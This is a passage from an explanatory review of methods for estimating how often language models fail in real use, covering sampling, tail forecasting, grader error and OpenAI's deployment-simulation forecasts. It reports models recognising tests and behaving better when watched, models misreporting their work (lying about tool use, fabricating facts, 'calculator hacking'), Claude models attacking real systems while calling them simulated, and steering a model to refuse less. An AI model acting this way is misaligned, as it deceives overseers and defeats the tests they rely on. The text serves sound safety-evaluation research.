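Two studies from 2026 tested how far these results carry over to language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) applied 13 sampling methods to 17 fine-tuned models that classify computer code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. Only some of the findings from image classifiers held. Selecting inputs by the model's uncertainty was good for finding errors early, while selecting them by how unusual they were for the model gave more reliable estimates of accuracy. Performance varied widely between tasks and models. The study covers only classification, where each answer is one or more labels, so it doesn't show how the methods perform on written responses.

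*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers models that write out their answers. A smaller or weaker model answers every question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers disagree in meaning. Groups that are large or produce inconsistent answers get more of the labelling budget. Testers then sample uniformly within each group and apply the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with target models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 series, the method cut squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling and needed on average 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

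These gains are modest compared with the best DeepEST results, but they came from a method that avoids individual weights. When Liu and colleagues gave each question its own chance of selection, the estimates were no better than with uniform sampling. The smaller model was often confident on questions where the target model was uncertain, so those questions got low chances of selection and large weights. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends using automatic scores to organise a simple human sample and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

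The longest-running application is at Pinterest, which measures the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no post has a chance of zero. A language model labels the selected posts, and the estimate corrects for their unequal chances of selection. A developer could apply the same method to logged conversations, or to a new model's replies in a deployment simulation.

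As with suites built from prompts that a model appeared to fail, false alarms are a particular problem when real violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues warn that they then distort the estimate more than missed violations do. If the grader's false-alarm rate f and the share r of real violations it catches are known, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

With f = 0.1% and r = 90%, a measured rate of 0.19% becomes 0.1%.

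False alarms would distort the estimate even more in the example of the million conversations. A grader that wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 safe conversations as failures has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm among the 500 unflagged ones, and each would add 1,980 false failures to the estimate. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, staff have the sampled posts labelled again and send the violations that affect the estimate most to experts before accepting the change. Testers of language models could do the same with every failure they find in an unflagged group.

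### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

All of these methods need the sample to contain some failures. Some failures, however, may occur only after millions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate to such failures from tests in which none occurred. The method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, which is p(x) for one particular kind of failure. A query that nearly always produces a safe response may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The highest of these probabilities indicate what a larger set of queries would contain.

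The method begins by measuring the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set and converting it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the far tail follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

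Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries by setting S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting ψ back to a probability.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring −ln p to about 2.05, so the forecast probability for the top 1 in 100,000 is about 0.13. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have produced no failures.

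For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used small subsets as tests and much larger ones as simulated deployments. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

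A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. But forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 when averaged on a logarithmic scale, both for the most dangerous query and for the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment would be harmful. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling responses. In a smaller experiment that did sample responses and checked them for a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

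The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which was true in the experiments because both sets came from the same 100,000 queries. A forecast based on a red-team suite therefore estimates what would happen if the same red team wrote many more prompts, and those prompts may be very different from what users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trials, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

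### Rare responses to a single prompt

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of responses per prompt, and testing a single response can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely response, but with 74.0% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

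To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make harmful responses more common and then correct for having done so. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample k responses r_1, …, r_k from this version and estimate the original model's failure probability on prompt x as

(1/k) Σ h(r_i) × P_original(r_i | x) / P_unsafe(r_i | x),

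where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. This is *importance sampling*, and it removes the bias for the same reason that dividing by an inclusion probability does.

Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 50. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 responses from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

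The estimate becomes unstable if the two versions differ too much, because a few responses then get enormous weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words, and choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

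They also used the method to test 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. These were ordinary paraphrases, not attacks, but they often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a failure probability of about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A suite that contains only one wording of each request can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of the failure rate, even if testers measure p(x) perfectly for that wording.

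Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrased prompts to predict the highest failure probability among the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close to the actual results. But the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both parts, so this was easier than predicting the response to entirely new requests.

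The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models. The experiments covered single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering. The judge's errors also carry over into the estimate. A small sample will probably miss any kind of harmful response that the original model produces but the unsafe version almost never does.

Even a perfect measurement of p(x) describes only prompt x, so forecasting the failure rate in use also requires a sample of real prompts. In principle, a developer could draw n logged prompts with known inclusion probabilities, estimate the failure probability p̂(x_i) of each by importance sampling, and calculate

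(1/N) Σ p̂(x_i) / π_i.

This would combine a deliberate search for risky prompts with one for rare responses, and the estimate would still be unbiased for the log. Angell and colleagues did not attempt this. They tested harmful requests and a small set of leading questions, and they describe estimating failure frequencies for ordinary prompts "in-the-wild" as a valuable next step.

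## Differences between test and use that reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting and unequal sampling adjust how much each test result counts. Neither can repair a result that would have been different in real use. Both methods assume that p(x) is the same in the test as in use. If it isn't, let p_test(x) be the chance of failure in the test and p_use(x) the chance when a user sends the same input. Even perfect weights then leave an error of

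Σ P(x) [p_use(x) − p_test(x)].

Suppose a model fails on 1% of fraud requests in a test and on 3% of identical requests in use. Even if the mix of requests in the test matched real traffic exactly, the measured failure rate for fraud requests would be only a third of the true rate.

### How often models recognise tests

One possible cause of differences between test and use is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

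Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They used a separate call to GPT-5.2 to classify each complete transcript as real use or a test. They used a monitor to check the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader will reward. They used another monitor to check for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which is a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

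| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight | Stated it was in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Replayed production conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% | 0% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% | 0% |
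| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0.84% | 0% |

The first column shows that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but it does not show that GPT-5.2 recognised them while working. The classifier had the whole transcript and answered a direct question, relying mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It classified almost every AIME transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in fewer than 2% of them.

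The rate also varied widely among the scheming tests behind the overall figure of 26.80%. About 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and the model stated that it was in a test in 43.7% of them. Among the other 14 scheming tests, the highest rate was 14%, and eight had no such statements. A developer therefore needs to measure awareness separately for each test. Replayed conversations came close to production on all three measures, which is a strong argument for building tests from real traffic.

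### Whether recognition changes behaviour

When a model recognises a test, this distorts the failure rate only if the model then behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests and 0.080 in production. Most of this gap exists because metagaming occurred much more often in the tests. The scores are also a monitor's reading of the transcripts, so they can't establish what the model would have done without metagaming.

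In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose the 55 harmful requests that most often led Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to mention a test, and sampled 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned that the user was testing its safety. Across all graded responses, it refused 44.7% of the time. If recognizing a test caused the whole difference, it lowered the failure rate from about 65% to 55%, on requests selected to provoke as much recognition as possible. This distortion is small compared with the selection effects in earlier examples, which were a hundredfold or more.

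But these figures are correlations, and a request that looks more dangerous may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. To isolate the cause, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning and let it continue. They report in their results section that the model complied more often after sentences about safety testing than after sentences about ability testing, but they report the opposite in their discussion. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of sentence led to more compliance.

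Testers can also tell a model what situation it is in. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better in tests, but adding that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, although one model complied 30 percentage points more often. These results fit Abdelnabi and Salem's earlier finding, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, that the effect of test awareness on safety differs between models. They do not show how a model behaves when it has to work out the situation for itself, as it usually does in real use, because users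 rarely say that a request is real.

A more direct approach is to alter the model's internal activity. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic found a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals that it was being tested. Suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects.

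However, these interventions may change more than the model's beliefs about testing. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being in a test. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary average levels. The share of responses that mentioned testing fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, refusals also fell, even in responses that didn't mention a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

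Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons contribute directly to refusal. When they kept that contribution and suppressed only the neurons' other effects, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing stayed rare. A tester who suppresses test awareness and sees more failures may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, so the measured failure rate could be higher than the rate in real use.

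A model's failure to mention testing doesn't prove that it is behaving as it would in use, either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program handles, more often in test-like settings. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between the two settings remained. In a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. They created this difference deliberately, so the experiment shows only that it can persist without any outward sign. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that an internal representation of testing does not reliably predict what a model writes or how it acts.

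A model's stated beliefs can also be wrong or self-serving. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning had led Claude Mythos 5 to describe real systems as simulated while attacking them. It also concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real.

For current models, the effect may still be limited. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to tell tests from real use internally, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Together, the experiments make it likely that recognizing tests makes some models look safer than they are. They don't provide a correction factor, because the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the test and the test's apparent purpose.

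### Context that a test leaves out

A suite prompt is often a single message, but a model's response also depends on earlier messages, uploaded files, tool results, and the system prompt, which holds instructions from the company running the product. Suppose 1 in 100 users who ask how many sleeping pills a person can safely take have mentioned suicidal thoughts earlier in the conversation, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 20% of them but to nobody else. The failure rate for this question in use is then 0.2%. A suite that sends the question alone would measure a failure rate of 0%, and reweighting can't correct this because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

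Missing context can also make a test too pessimistic. Many products have safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block harmful replies. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful and the filter blocks 90% of those, users receive harmful replies only 0.1% of the time. In the tests that led to the attacks on real systems, Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany its released models, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic later found that one released model's filters would have blocked the three attacks the company examined most closely.

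Replaying real conversations restores the earlier messages, but the software used for the replay may not match the product. Williams and colleagues measured how much this mattered for GPT-5.4 by comparing three rates for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. R_old is GPT-5.4's rate when it replies to conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which served as the forecast. R_new is its rate when it replies to replayed conversations from its own deployment, and R_prod is the rate in production. The ratio between the production rate and the forecast then splits into two factors:

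R_prod / R_old = (R_prod / R_new) × (R_new / R_old).

The first factor compares the same model on conversations from the same period, so apart from chance it reflects only the replay environment. The second reflects the change in conversations between the two deployments. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the replay of new conversations gives 20, and production gives 60, then the forecast is too low by a factor of six. The replay environment accounts for a factor of three and the change in conversations for a factor of two. The two factors can also offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate by chance.

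For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If changed conversations account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

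Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replayed responses with software other than what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. OpenAI calls the finding good news in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), because it expects a replay environment to be easier to improve than a forecast of what users will ask. That is reasonable for successive versions of one chatbot, but a model with a major new tool could change what people ask much more than GPT-5.4 did, and a perfect replay environment would not correct for that.

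Replays also test only the next reply. All earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so a replay cannot show whether a new model would gradually encourage a user's delusions over 20 exchanges. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several replies. This suggests that testing only one reply has little effect on the average rates they tracked, but it is weaker evidence about failures that build up slowly.

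### Simulating tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for AI agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An agent might read and edit a program's files and send requests to network services. Those files and services may have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harms the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to the Codex coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave this model the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With the copy of the code, the model could run many commands instead of guessing their results.

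Another model tested the realism of the simulations by trying to tell a task's real ending from a simulated one. Without the added resources, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated ending can be convincing without containing the right number of failures. A more relevant check compared the rates of misaligned behaviour directly. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI says, its rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

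The original task record is also least useful when a new model takes a very different path from the old one, and a new kind of failure may begin on such a path.

### Errors by the grader

Even if the model behaves identically in test and use, the grader can make the two rates look very different. Let r be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of safe responses it wrongly flags). Then

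observed rate = s × r + f × (1 − r).

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, then on a suite where the model truly fails 20% of the time, the observed failure rate is 18.8% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), which is close to the true rate. In use, where the model truly fails 0.01% of the time, the observed rate is about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times too high, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged responses are real failures. The true failure rate on the suite is 2,000 times the true rate in use, but the observed rate is only about 19 times higher.

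Solving the equation for r gives the same correction as in the Pinterest example, (observed rate − f) / (s − f). It works well if testers know s and f exactly. The table shows the results when the true false-positive rate is 1% but testers estimate it slightly too low or too high.

| Setting | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with f = 0.9% | Corrected with f = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 20% | 18.8% | 20.1% | 19.9% |
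| Real use | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.12% | −0.10% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f hardly affects the suite rate, but it makes the corrected rate in use either 12 times too high or negative. The correction subtracts two almost equal numbers, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. To measure f with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, half the true failure rate, testers would have to run the grader on about 4 million responses they knew to be safe. Even if they knew f exactly, a corrected rate based on a million graded conversations would have a standard error slightly larger than the true failure rate.

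Checks of graders are usually far smaller. Zhuang and Aranguri judged for themselves whether each of 40 responses mentioned a test, and agreed with their grader on 90%. With so few responses, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. This check is adequate for the differences of 24 to 46 percentage points they reported, but far too imprecise for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

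Having experts recheck the flagged responses is more practical. In a million conversations, the grader in the example would flag about 90 real failures and 10,000 safe responses. Removing the safe ones leaves an estimate of 0.009%, which testers can divide by the sensitivity, s. An error in s then changes the result only in proportion, so assuming 90% when s is really 80% makes the estimate about 11% too low. Measuring s is still difficult because the missed failures are scattered among 990,000 unflagged conversations.

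A grader's error rates may also change with the material. Nayan and colleagues graded the same responses with a language model and with a simple keyword search. On plain requests, the language model and the keyword search gave almost the same average compliance rate, 18.0% and 17.9%. When the requests came with a statement that the situation was real, the rates were 12.2% and 17.3%. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the plain requests, 21 were statistically significant using the language model's grades and only one using the keyword search's. Testers who had compared the graders only on plain requests would have missed this disagreement. A grader validated on a test suite may likewise make different errors on real conversations.

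OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's reasoning, for example to tell whether it knew that a claim was invented. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The graders would then catch a smaller share of misbehaviour, even if the models misbehaved just as often.

A forecast can match the production rate even if the graders make mistakes, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. Their graders flagged self-harm failures in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in production. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 safe replies in every 100,000, false alarms would make up more than half of that rate, and the forecast would include them too.

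## How well suites have predicted failure rates in production

The most direct way to test whether a suite predicts failures in use is to forecast a failure rate from its score, release the model and count the failures. This requires production logs, so few people outside the AI companies can do it. Williams and colleagues did it for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and their study is the main public evidence on how closely test results match measured production rates.

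### Forecasts for three releases

The study draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Graders based on GPT-5 checked the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with a violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty about its own work, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't.

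The forecasts came from deployment simulation, in which each new model answered messages that users had sent to its predecessor. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model. GPT-5, the earliest of the four models, is only a starting point, so the forecasts cover the other three releases.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production rates. The new forecasts couldn't have been tuned to those rates, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

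### Turning a suite score into a rate

Deployment simulation was compared with two other prediction methods. One was to assume that each failure would stay as common as with the previous model. The other was Challenging Prompts, the suite of production prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The suite covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

OpenAI chose these prompts because they had caused failures before, so the raw scores are far too high to serve as forecasts. To give the suite a fair chance, Williams and colleagues converted its scores into rates. For each category they fitted the line

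ln q = α ln x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the suite and q its failure rate in production. They found α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's suite score to get a forecast. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as often on the suite should fail twice as often in use. If α is 0.5, it should fail about 1.4 times as often. Because a rate of zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count and one test to every total.

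Each line has two parameters fitted to only three models, so a chance fluctuation in one model can change its slope a lot. For sexual content, the published figures give a slope (α) of about −1, because the earlier models that did worse on the suite happened to do better in production. When GPT-5.4's suite failure rate rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, the formula predicted that production failures would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000 replies, but they rose to 110.2.

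The table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its measured rates, all per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Measured rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
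| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The suite's predictions were least accurate where GPT-5.4 passed every prompt. On non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the suite failure rate fell from 7.7% to zero, and the formula forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in production. The measured rate was 11.4, about 16 times the forecast, so GPT-5.4 was still failing on users' requests almost as often as GPT-5.2. On extremism, no model in the series had failed a suite prompt, so the suite results gave no sign that the production rate would rise more than fivefold.

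### Did simulation give better rates?

Deployment simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. To test whether this could be luck, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K failures in N sampled conversations:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The score is lowest when p equals the observed rate. If the two methods were equally good, the difference between their scores in any category could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of signs, and simulation leads by at least the observed margin in 24 of them. The p-value is therefore 24/512, or 0.047.

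The p-value for the comparison between simulation and the Challenging Prompts suite was 0.135 with the forecasts from before the release and 0.006 with the April forecasts. Williams and colleagues then found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it made the suite look better and raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the production rates, they say the result should not count as confirmatory. It is moderate evidence that simulation predicts production rates better than this suite does.

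The summed differences in published scores show that the Challenging Prompts forecasts were also clearly worse than simply assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The errors came partly from the formula, since one that stayed closer to the previous rates would have avoided the worst misses. But any formula would have had to rely on data from only three earlier models.

Simulation itself did not beat the previous rates. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66), and the overall result depends on three categories.

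| Category | Measured rate | Deployment simulation | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, a change that no one could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. It wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half. If fabricated facts were excluded, simulation would do better on average than the old rate. The registered analysis had favoured simulation, partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because one category can reverse the result, the data can't show whether simulation or the old rate is the better predictor on average.

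The scoring rule also gives common failures most of the weight. For rare events, the penalty for forecasting p when the true rate is q is roughly q ln(q/p) − q + p. By this formula, the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 but received a larger penalty than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and received about a fortieth of the penalty for fabricated facts. The p-values are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are for rare and serious failures, which a safety team may care about most.

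### Why the headline accuracy looks higher

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for all three releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. That is impressive for events this rare, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change gives almost the same median error, based on the published rates.

The correlation between forecast and measured rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts, has a similar weakness. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that identifies the common ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with measured rates works out at 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

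Williams and colleagues argue that forecasts matter most when a rate changes a lot. Simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate better than GPT-5.2's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the two rates differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The argument is sensible, but the comparison favors simulation because it singles out categories where assuming no change was wrong, which a developer can't do before release.

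A developer can see in advance how far each forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The rate then moved in the predicted direction for five of them and in the opposite direction for three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking). A forecast of a large change was worth investigating, but not reliable enough to act on alone.

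The old rates are hard to beat partly because a single forecast can't capture how much a rate changes while a model is in use. When Williams and colleagues followed the earlier models week by week, the typical category's rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have nothing to do with users, since OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings during deployment.

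Of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content in GPT-5.4, eight were too low and two were too high. Underestimating is the worse error when deciding whether to release a model, so a cautious developer would add a margin to the forecast.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

Simulation did better at the simpler task of predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates for the old and new models, so any bias that affects both cancels out. The simulated rate of harassment fell from 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 29.2 for GPT-5.2. The real rate was about twice as high, but it also fell, from 70.4 to 56.0.

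There are 27 comparisons with Challenging Prompts, one for each of nine categories in each of three releases. Williams and colleagues report the first two rows of the table, and the other rows can be calculated from their published rates.

| Comparisons counted | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Production rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
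| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Production rate changed by less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The method's own rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 10 of 12 | 13 of 17 |

The study's most quoted result is the contrast between 12 and 7 out of 13. Three of the suite's six misses concern extremism, where every model scored zero failures, so the suite made no prediction. Counting these as errors is fair, because a suite too easy to register any failures is no use for forecasting. But all three come from one saturated category, and without them the gap shrinks from five comparisons out of 13 to two out of ten.

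The last row is closest to a developer's real position because it uses only test results from before release. When simulation indicated a large change, the direction was right 10 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 17 for Challenging Prompts. By this measure, the suite is a useful warning sign and nearly as accurate as simulation, even though its scores predicted the rates themselves poorly.

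These counts are less certain than they look because the comparisons aren't independent. A single change in training can raise failure rates in several categories at once, as may have happened with GPT-5.1, when harassment, hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors all at least doubled. The comparisons also come from only three releases, which is a small sample regardless of how many categories each release has.

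### Failures nobody was looking for

Williams and colleagues also had an automated auditor read the simulated replies and look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They know of one significant new kind in the releases they studied, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, and they found that the audit would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging, but this kind was easy to catch. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the whole study, and the team already knew about it.

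The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations. In a sample of 700,000, a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one rises to as much as 5%. The audit of production found none, as predicted. However, the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every new kind of failure that appears at least ten times, and the one retrospective success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that.

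### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting failure rates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, which is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy given the age of the conversations.

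WildChat was less helpful for comparing models. Predictions based on it about which of two models would fail less often in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common in a model, but should be wary of using it to decide which of two similar models is safer.

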